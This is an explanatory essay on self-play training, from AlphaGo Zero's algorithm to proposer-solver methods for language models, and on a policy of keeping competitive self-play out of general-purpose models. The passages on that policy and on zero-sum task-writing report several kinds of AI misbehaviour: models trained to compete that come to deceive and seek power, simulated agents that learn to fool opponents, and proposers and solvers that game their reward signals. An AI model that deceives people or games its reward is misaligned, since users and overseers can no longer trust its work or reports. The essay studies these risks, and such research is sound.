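# Self-play as a way past human data, and the cost of keeping it out of general-purpose AI models

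## What self-play is and what has to be decided

Self-play is a way of training an AI system in which its opponents, or the tasks it practises on, come from copies or earlier versions of itself. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself, and in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used self-play to bring a backgammon program to the level of human experts, according to a 2018 article in Quanta Magazine. The method became famous through the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had started out by imitating human players, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, studied no human games and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

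In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that it was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Much of the later interest in self-play comes from the hope that it could also free AI models that write text and software from those limits. Whether it could, and whether developers should try, depends on details of how self-play works.

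### One round of training

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Nobody has to show it the right action. In supervised learning, the training data contain the right answers, often from people, and the program learns to reproduce them. The first AlphaGo used both methods. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, says that AlphaGo's developers trained a neural network to predict the moves in 160,000 games between strong human players, then refined it through self-play.

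AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes in a board position and puts out two things: a probability p for each possible move, and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network starts with random settings, so the first games consist of random moves. Training then repeats this loop:

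1. The best player so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it searches ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search begins with moves that the network rates highly and shifts towards those that turn out well. How often it visited each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, usually much better than p because they rest on looking ahead.
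2. The rules determine the winner of each game. Every position in it then gets a label z, which is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
3. An algorithm adjusts the network to make p more like π and v more like z.
4. The adjusted network plays 400 games against the current best player. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of games.

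The adjustment in step 3 minimises the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the forecast was wrong. For example, if v was 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the network's parameters, θ, small, which helps prevent the network from memorising the training games.

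A better network makes the search stronger, a stronger search produces better games, and training on those games improves the network further. The only outside inputs are the rules, a little knowledge of the board's geometry and a lot of computation. Even after training, much of the playing strength comes from the search. The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with search. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of the time.

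The 100–0 match came after three days of training and 4.9 million games. Leaving out human data explains only part of the score, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design each added about 600 Elo points. For a cleaner comparison, they also trained the same kind of network only to predict expert moves. That network became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

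AlphaGo Master is more relevant here because it began with human games, much as all of today's language models begin with human data. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but kept some hand-built features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11, with a rating of 5,185 against 4,858. So in Go, imitation alone fell far short of AlphaGo Zero, while self-play that started from human games reached most of its strength.

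### Why the opponent fits, and why Go does

A beginner who plays only against champions loses every game and so learns little about which moves were better. In self-play, the first opponent is as weak as the learner, and the two improve together. Plaat credits this ordering from easy to hard, known as a curriculum, for AlphaGo Zero training in days when AlphaGo had needed weeks or months. A curriculum is self-generated when a model makes its own sequence of training tasks and the sequence changes as the model improves. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, described the pressure of self-play to Quanta Magazine: "anytime you discover a small thing, your opponent immediately uses it against you".

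Self-play tasks can also keep getting harder without a designer having to change them. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, put pairs of simulated bodies into simple contests such as sumo wrestling, where the winner received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. After an early phase that rewarded basic skills like standing up, the bodies learned to tackle, duck and block, though nobody had written a reward for those moves. In a post on the work, OpenAI argued that human-designed tasks limit an agent to problems people can think of, whereas thousands of matches against ever better versions of itself do not.

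This is competitive self-play, in which one copy earns reward for another's failure. An agent can get stuck in cycles when it forgets how to beat its earlier versions, according to *MAESTRO* (2023), a paper on training several agents together. AlphaGo Zero showed no such oscillations. Bansal and colleagues found that training only against the latest opponent let one side pull so far ahead that the other never recovered, and they got steadier results by drawing opponents at random from older versions. In the video game StarCraft, plain self-play was not enough to produce strong players. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes how DeepMind instead combined imitation of human games with a league of varied opponents, some of which trained specifically to exploit the main agent's weaknesses.

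Go is close to an ideal case for self-play. Its rules are exact, so a computer can play out any line of moves, and millions of practice games require only computation. The winner is also certain, provided the scoring rules suit a program. In *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*, an interview published by Dwarkesh Patel, the robotics researcher Eric Jang points out that human players end a game by agreeing on who holds what, which is awkward for a program. Go programs therefore train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which settle every final position mechanically. These rules serve as the verifier, the AI training term for whatever decides that an answer is right.

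Both players also see the whole board. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games where nothing is hidden and one side's gain is the other's loss. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that games are "a very, very unusual thing." Hidden information is probably the lesser obstacle to using self-play elsewhere, since programs trained by self-play had already reached superhuman level at poker by 2017. Stating the goal is harder. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and weigh human life properly in uncertain situations, and no rulebook turns that into a score of +1 or −1.

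### General-purpose models and narrow systems

Developers train the leading language models differently. The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes this stage as creating the model's abilities and later training as mostly drawing them out. Later training can still matter a great deal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all its progress in that period came from what followed pretraining. Pretraining has been improving again since then.

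Training after pretraining includes practice on example answers, learning from people's ratings and, especially for mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this last method, the model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a verifier can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The verifier checks each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the steps in the successful ones more likely.

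This resembles AlphaGo Zero's training in that a mechanical check supplies the reward. But there is no opponent, and in the basic version people supply a fixed set of problems, which does not get harder as the model improves. When the solve rate on a problem (the share of attempts that succeed) is 0% or 100%, all attempts earn the same reward, so the model can't learn by comparing them. Self-play could in principle keep the problems at the right level, either by having one copy of the model write them for another to solve or by having copies compete against each other.

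Language models also get coarser feedback than AlphaGo did. Patel observes that AlphaGo's search provided a better move to aim for on every turn, while simple reinforcement learning on a language model has to identify which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer. Self-play would not automatically give a language model anything like AlphaGo's search, so how fast AlphaGo Zero improved is a poor guide to what self-play would do for a language model.

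Developers train general-purpose models, such as the leading language models, for a wide range of tasks. A narrow system serves one bounded domain, such as Go or formal proof (mathematics written so that a computer can check every step). A general method can still produce narrow systems, as it did with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied one algorithm to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They trained a separate copy for each game, so each of the three resulting players was narrow. The chess player overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, within four hours of training and lost none of the 100 games in a later match against it.

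The EU's AI Act already draws a line of this sort, though loosely. As quoted by the European Commission, it counts a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model built for a specific task, such as weather modelling, probably falls outside this definition. The guidelines don't define "significant generality", as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge pointed out in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

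### The decision

The choice is whether to keep competitive self-play out of general-purpose models. A developer could adopt such a rule for itself, or a government could impose one. This policy, called confinement here, would still allow competitive self-play in narrow systems such as AlphaZero, but would bar developers from training a general-purpose model by rewarding it for beating copies of itself.

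Those who would keep self-play out of general-purpose models fear that a model trained to beat opponents will learn to deceive them and seek power over them, and will carry those habits into its other work. The simulated sumo wrestlers trained by Bansal and colleagues learned to fool their opponents. That is harmless in a simulation, but it might not be in a system that also handles people's money or writes their software. On the other side, the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, among others, argue that AI will have to learn mainly from its own experience to go beyond what people know.

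Apart from how serious the danger is, the judgement depends on four quantities. The first is how much the limited supply of human data holds models back. If human text and problems written by people can improve general-purpose models a good deal further, giving up self-play sacrifices little capability for now. The second is how much self-play adds over the best training method that confinement would still allow, which may include having models write their own practice problems without competing. That difference is the capability lost under the policy. A large gain over a weak baseline would be little evidence of its size.

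How much training a restriction on self-play would rule out depends on what it covers. A ban on games with a winner and a loser would not affect most of today's language-model training. A ban on every method in which a model sets tasks for its own copies would affect much more, including training that involves hardly any competition, and the wider ban might add little safety.

Finally, the decision depends on what rivals would do. If one developer holds back and its competitors go ahead, only that developer loses capability, and the feared models may be built anyway. Developers have begun to discuss shared restraint. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI proposes limits that companies would commit not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. However, those limits would depend mainly on how well a model predicts text, and would not single out self-play or any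 other training method.

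## Establishing whether human data is the limit

Arguments for self-play often start from the claim that human data has become the limit on AI. This can mean that developers are running out of good text to train on, that a model that learns by imitating people cannot become better than they are, or that people cannot write enough hard problems, with answers, to keep a strong model learning. Each limit calls for a different remedy. A developer short of text could look for ways to help a model learn more from each page, for example, but that would not produce new practice problems. Only a shortage of problems is a direct reason for models to write their own.

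### The stock of text

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the effective stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and counts good text several times, since a model can usefully train on the same document more than once. If training sets kept growing at the same rate, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

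That period has now begun, but the leading developers rarely publish how much text they use. The amount of computation used in training gives a rough estimate. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token. At 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that DeepMind researchers recommended in 2022, a pretraining run of 10²⁶ operations would cover about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of Epoch AI's estimate. But developers often train smaller models on much more text per parameter, because they are cheaper to run. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained with the same number of operations, would cover about 167 trillion tokens, which is more than half the estimate. So developers could have used only a small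 part of the stock or more than half of it.

A better test is whether pretraining still improves models. The 2022 DeepMind study, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, found that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, roughly follows

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and E is the part of the text that no model could predict. The other letters are constants. The researchers estimated β at about 0.28, so halving the last term takes about 12 times as much text. A developer with no new text and no better methods could shrink only the middle term, by building larger models, and progress would slow.

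The opposite has happened at OpenAI. The company tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. Assuming natural logarithms, these models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

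OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary research then produced results all at once. Neither explanation requires or rules out a large new supply of human text, and text written by other models may have contributed.

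The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz, who relays the worry, thinks this unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the figures don't correct for that, the flat stretch before 2026 may hide some progress, and the later acceleration would look bigger than it was. However, Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, using the same test data and tokeniser. That is well below the level of about 0.90 at which most of OpenAI's models had stayed for years. The main reservation is that all these figures come from code, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of text.

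People have mistaken a pause in pretraining for its end before. In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs. A year later, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed the pause mainly to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computation into performance, rather than to a shortage of text.

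Models can also improve a great deal while their pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI that compares models' loss with their scores on an index of capabilities. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss between 0.902 and 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored only 137. The gains at constant loss came largely from reinforcement learning.

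Kaplan also attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms rather than more computation. This doesn't prove that developers have solved the data problem, because an algorithm that saves computation doesn't necessarily save text. But a shortage of text has not stopped progress so far, in pretraining or after it, so it is a weak reason to think that general-purpose models need self-play now.

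### Imitation and its source

The second claim would hold even if the supply of text were endless. Its best-known defence is the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton. They accept that imitating people has given language models broad competence. But a new theorem or technology is by definition missing from existing human data, so they don't expect a model to discover one by imitation. They want models to learn instead from experience, meaning data that a system produces by acting in an environment and observing what happens. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

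Silver and Sutton also object to training on people's ratings. If a person scores a plan by reading it, and nobody tries it, the model can't learn that a plan the rater disliked would have worked. They therefore want rewards that depend on the consequences of the model's actions in its environment.

Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel, which gave the field a quick start but will run out, and learning from experience to a renewable fuel. He also gives the example of a language model in a world where everyone believes the Earth is flat. If the model learns from what people there have written and can't test the belief against the world, it will still conclude that the Earth is flat, however well it reasons.

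A model that learns from many people can do better than any one of them if their mistakes differ. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer will therefore be more accurate than anyone it learned from. A model can also combine facts that no single person has put together. But pooling doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, as in the flat-Earth world, where more text only makes the model more confident that the Earth is flat.

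So imitation can exceed each of its sources, though it cannot correct an error they all share. Models that began by learning from human data can also get beyond what people know. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. No human text contained such a proof. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

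This doesn't refute Silver and Sutton, because these models were trained with reinforcement learning after they had learned by imitation in pretraining. The companies haven't disclosed enough to show which stage mattered most. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the major results began when it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI credits pretraining, but Mowshowitz points out that many things were improving at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics. OpenAI's account gives no details of the problems the model practised on after pretraining, or of who or what wrote them, so it is not evidence that self-play was necessary or that OpenAI managed without it.

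Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, because a proof follows from axioms that people have already written down, and a computer can check it without any observations of the world. Success in mathematics is therefore little evidence that a model could correct a false belief about the world, such as that the Earth is flat.

### The supply of problems

If reinforcement learning is what takes models past imitation, they need something to practise on. A fixed set of problems loses its value as the model improves, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly. Suppose that the model makes eight attempts at each problem and that each attempt succeeds with probability p, the solve rate. Comparing the attempts teaches the model something only if some succeed and others fail. The chance of that is

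1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

At a solve rate of 50%, more than 99% of problems produce a mixed result. At 95% only about 34% do, and at 99% about 8%. The formula is symmetrical, so problems that the model solves 1% of the time produce mixed results as rarely as those it solves 99% of the time. A developer can have the model make more attempts at each problem, but then each useful comparison takes more computation, and eventually the developer has to replace the problems with harder ones.

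Replacement problems become harder to write as the model approaches expert level, because fewer people can write one that challenges it and each one takes them longer. But where a verifier can check any answer, nobody has to know the answer in advance. The usual version of the claim overstates the difficulty because it doesn't separate writing a problem from knowing its answer. Lean, for example, can confirm a proof that no human has ever seen, so someone only has to state the theorem, and mathematicians have already stated thousands that they can't prove.

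But a model learns little from famous open problems if it fails every attempt. It needs easier problems that lead up to the hard one, such as a special case or an intermediate result, and different ones a month later. A model could supply these itself, because it can produce problems in huge numbers and its own solve rate shows which are at the right level.

The leading developers disclose little about how many problems they use or how quickly their models master them, so it is hard to say how close people are to the limit of what they can supply. The large gains from GPT-4o to o3 show that reinforcement learning could still improve models a lot at that point, but not how much longer human-written problems would have been enough. Of the three claims, this one is the best reason for a self-generated curriculum, but it is supported mostly by an argument about how training works. It is not a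 reason for competition, because a model can write useful problems for a copy of itself without being rewarded when the copy fails.

### What a model can learn from its own data

A learner with no books, internet connection or senses could still learn a lot if it had enough time and an interpreter for the programming language Python. It could write programs, run them and read the output. This would let it find out which numbers are prime, which methods of sorting a list are fastest, and how to write programs that pass its own tests. It could also write down the rules of a game like Go and learn to play it well, much as AlphaGo Zero did. But it could not find out the boiling point of water, what a judge decided last week or what most English words mean, because nothing it could compute depends on these things.

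In one sense, the learner gains no information even about Go, since the rules already determine the best move in every position. In practice nobody can work through every possible game, so a player who knows only the rules is still a beginner, and becoming skilled takes computation. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with AlphaZero. A short program can generate all of AlphaZero's training games, but the finished network is vastly larger than the program because it stores what was computed during training.

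Cowsik and colleagues, who include researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford, also carried out something close to the thought experiment. They started with two small language models with random settings. One, the proposer, wrote short programs in a very simple programming language. A computer ran each program, which printed a string of bytes. The other model, the solver, was trained to predict each byte from those before it. Neither model trained on text, images or anything else from the outside world.

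The difficult part was choosing a reward for the proposer. Rewarding it for output that the solver predicts badly might seem natural, but random bytes are very hard to predict and there is nothing in them to learn. A proposer with that reward could do well by printing noise. After trying several alternatives, the researchers settled on

r = |⟨g, P ⊙ (θ_half − θ_now)⟩|

θ_now is the solver's current parameters and θ_half is its parameters halfway through the training so far, so the difference between them shows what it has been learning. The gradient g describes how changes to the parameters would affect the solver's error on the new output, and P rescales each parameter as the training algorithm does. The reward is high when learning from the new output would continue the solver's recent progress. It should be low if the solver has already mastered the program, because g should be close to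 zero, or if the output is noise, because g should point in an unrelated direction.

The researchers then tested the solver on real data it had not been trained on, including text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its predictions improved steadily with the computation spent on self-play, following a power law. For most kinds of data, the exponent was similar to those other researchers had found when training directly on such data. The solver also learned to pick up new tasks from examples, and after enough of them it could reverse a string of characters with almost 100% accuracy.

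A comparison with random programs shows what the proposer contributed. The researchers trained another model on programs in the same language, drawn from a fixed distribution that favours short ones, and it improved much more slowly than the model trained with the proposer. Among 164 million such random programs, the researchers found some that print arithmetic sequences like 1, 3, 5, 7, but none that print the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric sequence. The proposer had found programs for both by round 512 of training.

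Cowsik and colleagues explain these results by splitting the data term in Hoffmann's formula in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_c is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts that happen to be true of a particular world or collection of data. D_u is the amount of universal structure, such as repetition, nesting and recursion, found in all kinds of data. Self-play can increase D_u as long as computation is available, but it does not change D_c. The model's predictions therefore improve at a familiar rate, but towards a worse final level than training on real data would allow. The researchers accept this limit and write that "facts about a particular world must ultimately enter through interaction with that world".

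The formula is the researchers' interpretation, and the experiment didn't measure the two kinds of information separately. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and leading language models are thousands of times larger. The researchers also used some real data, web text and DNA, to choose settings such as the learning rate. Still, the experiment is good evidence that part of what models normally learn from human text has nothing to do with humans, and that a model can generate that part for itself.

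*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes another way of separating skills from facts. It trains a language model entirely on artificial languages, using a program that invents a new one for every training sequence. Because no language repeats, memorising one doesn't help, and the model can improve only by getting better at working out an unfamiliar language from the earlier tokens in the sequence.

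In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and Silver argue that any fixed procedure for making synthetic data, which is training data produced by a program or model, will soon fall behind a learner that keeps improving. According to Understanding AI, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Anthropic had held back its large model Claude 3.5 Opus and used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on a large model's output can bring a small model closer to the large one, but it doesn't give the large one anything new to learn from.

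The slow progress on randomly drawn programs supports Sutton's objection, and the proposer in that experiment avoids it by adapting to the solver. But Cowsik and colleagues also trained a model on another fixed source, sentences from artificial grammars that people had designed to have the nested structure of language. Training on these sentences beat self-play on text and code, while self-play did much better on images, music and speech. At this small scale, at least, a fixed source that suits the subject can be better than an adaptive one that has to discover everything.

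Sutton and Silver's idea of experience also includes contact with the world, which neither a Python interpreter nor a game between two copies of a model provides. A general-purpose model that has read most of the internet starts with far more facts than the learner in the thought experiment, and self-play could help it work out what follows from them. This could be very useful in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. In medicine, self-play could improve a model's reasoning about how a drug might act, but the model would still need data from patients to find out whether the drug works.

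## Sorting training methods by how much competition they contain

Researchers use "self-play" both for copies of a model competing and for one copy writing exercises for another, although neither copy has to lose in the second case. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-play" and "self-refine" cover very different ambitions.

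For a decision about confinement, the useful distinction is who gains when a copy fails. On that basis, training methods fall into five groups, from most to least competitive:

1. Two copies play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.
2. A proposer earns reward when the solver struggles with its tasks.
3. A proposer earns reward when its tasks help the solver towards a target.
4. A fixed proposer supplies tasks but learns nothing from how the solver does.
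5. One model trains on tasks that people wrote.

### Games with a loser

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. The prompt specifies which side the model is playing. Each side receives a reward only at the end of a game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The games are zero-sum, meaning the two sides' rewards always add up to zero, so anything that helps one side, including a good bluff at poker, hurts the other equally.

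Task-writing can also be zero-sum. In the basic version of the method in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes an instruction, the solver responds several times, and a separate model scores the responses. The proposer's reward is minus the average score, so it does best by writing instructions that the solver can't carry out. After 1,000 rounds of training, the proposer wrote an instruction that called for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in one scuba tank.

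Some of these experiments eventually degenerated into nonsense. In one common case, the solver answered most requests in Python code because the scoring model scored it highly. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score, for the quality of the exchange, to both copies' rewards. Both can now gain at once, so the game is no longer zero-sum, but the proposer still benefits when the solver does badly on the original score.

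### Proposers that gain from difficulty

A simpler way to discourage impossible tasks is to pay nothing for them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model write and solve puzzles about short Python programs. The solver might have to predict a program's output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. If s is the solve rate, the proposer's reward is

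r = 1 − s when 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 when s = 0 or s = 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained the proposer and solver as two separate copies and used a rule that peaks at a solve rate of one half:

r = 1 − 2|s − ½|

The table compares these rules with the zero-sum one when the solver makes eight attempts at a task and a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong.

| Successes out of 8 | Zero-sum rule (−s) | Absolute Zero rule | R-Zero rule |
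|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the solver gets a task right twice, the proposer's reward is 0.75 under the Absolute Zero rule and 0.5 under the R-Zero rule. If the solver gets it right four times, the rewards are 0.5 and 1. If the solver never gets it right, the reward is 0 under both rules, but the zero-sum rule gives the proposer its highest possible reward.

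The proposer's reward is only partly opposed to the solver's. Under the Absolute Zero rule, each extra failure by the solver raises the proposer's reward as long as the solver still succeeds at least once. Under the R-Zero rule, extra failures raise the proposer's reward only while the solver succeeds more than half the time. Below that point, the proposer's reward rises when the solver does better, so the R-Zero rule is less competitive.

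The Absolute Zero rule might seem to favour tasks that are almost impossible, since a single success in eight earns the most. But such tasks often produce no successes at all. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This is highest when p is about 0.26, so a proposer that maximised its average reward would set tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

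R-Zero (Huang et al.) differs from the table in that it has no verifier. The solver answers each question ten times, the most common answer counts as correct, and s is the share of answers that agree with it. A solver that makes the same mistake ten times therefore appears to have mastered the question. The rule measures how much the solver's answers vary, which is only a rough guide to how often they are right.

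*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun et al., 2025) applies a harsher version of the Absolute Zero rule to real software. One model acts first as proposer, planting a bug and weakening the tests that would reveal it, and then as solver, trying to repair the program. If the solver fixes the bug in some but not all of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction that succeed. The proposer earns −0.8 for a bug that is always or never fixed and −1 for an invalid one. A bug fixed in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.55, and one fixed in four earns only 0.1.

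Wei and colleagues also tried a reward that checked only whether the bug was valid and ignored the solver's results. The trained model did almost as well. They attribute this to the solve rate being a weak and noisy signal, since a single number doesn't indicate what made a bug hard. This is one experiment with one model, but it suggests that some methods could drop their competitive element with little loss in performance.

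### Proposers that gain from progress

Two tasks with the same solve rate can differ greatly in how useful they are. If a model gets half of its long multiplications and half of its geometry proofs right, practising the proofs will prepare it better for a geometry exam. Some researchers therefore reward the proposer for how much a task helps the solver progress towards a target.

*CompassPlay* (2026) compares two ways of doing this. In an earlier method called SOAR, a copy of the solver trains on a group of generated problems and is then tested on reference problems. The proposer's reward is the improvement in the copy's score. This measures progress directly, but it takes a lot of compute. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation of SOAR, each update of the proposer required 16 smaller training runs.

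CompassPlay itself estimates the benefit without any extra training runs. Its reward is

r = cos(g_task, g_target)

Here g_task is the gradient of the solver's error on the new task, which determines the direction in which learning from the task would change the solver's parameters. g_target is the same gradient for a set of target problems. The reward is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In one experiment, the practice tasks were all about code, while the targets were 32 mathematics problems that the proposer was never given.

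The proposer that Cowsik and colleagues trained also belongs in this group. They rewarded it for continuing the solver's recent progress, so nobody had to choose target problems.

Solve rates still matter a little in CompassPlay, because a task earns this reward only if the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Within that range, an extra failure doesn't increase the proposer's reward. The proposer is rewarded when the solver improves, so the two copies are more like partners than opponents.

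A proposer that works as the solver's partner can still game its reward. In a second CompassPlay experiment, on theorem proving, the proposer could see the theorem whose proof defined the target. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems it wrote were near copies of that theorem. A copy points the solver in exactly the right direction but teaches it almost nothing new. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how different the new theorem was reduced the copying.

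*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines difficulty and progress. The proposer writes a theorem that should help with one the solver hasn't yet proved. The proposer's reward is (1 − s) multiplied by a score for relevance and clarity from a third copy of the model. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. The proposer still gains from the solver's failures, but not on irrelevant problems.

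### Fixed proposers and human-written tasks

DeepMind based its theorem prover AlphaProof on AlphaZero, but AlphaProof has no opponent. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares proving a theorem to a single-player game. In Go, self-play can reach every position from the same empty board. A theorem prover has no such starting point, so it needs a large collection of statements to work on.

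To build the collection, a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million mathematical problems from ordinary language into about 80 million statements in Lean. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any valid statement, even if it didn't match the original problem.

A scheduling program then chose which problems AlphaProof should attempt. It favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof had recently solved on some attempts but not others, and gave low priority to problems that it always or never solved. The curriculum therefore adapted to the solver, much as it does in Absolute Zero. But the scheduler followed a fixed rule, and no model was rewarded when AlphaProof failed. The translator did improve during the project, but it learned from translations that matched experts' versions.

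For especially hard problems, DeepMind gave Gemini 791 examples of how to vary a problem and had it write hundreds of thousands of variants of each one, such as simpler or more general versions. Gemini received no reward for how difficult the variants were. AlphaProof trained on them before trying the original problem again. It used this method on the three problems it solved at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, spending two to three days on each.

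Training on variants raised the share of problems AlphaProof solved in a set of past Olympiad problems from 43.7% to 58.3%. It also used about 1,000 times as much computation per problem, which may explain part of the gain. Still, AlphaProof reached this level without a proposer that learned to make it fail. Strictly speaking, its method isn't self-play, because a different model supplied the tasks.

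The least competitive group is basic reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which people write the problems. The training algorithm compares several attempts at each problem, but the copies of the model don't compete with each other, because the verifier gives every correct attempt full marks regardless of how the others did.

### What a zero-sum game guarantees

In zero-sum games, equilibrium provides a standard of good play that doesn't depend on human judgement. A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, and it can include random choices. Two strategies form an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own.

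In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. If the players alternate roles, that result is zero, so a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, even to an opponent who knows the strategy.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is the average amount that the best possible opponent would win against the strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can play paper every time. Someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, draws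 a quarter and loses a quarter. Someone who plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.
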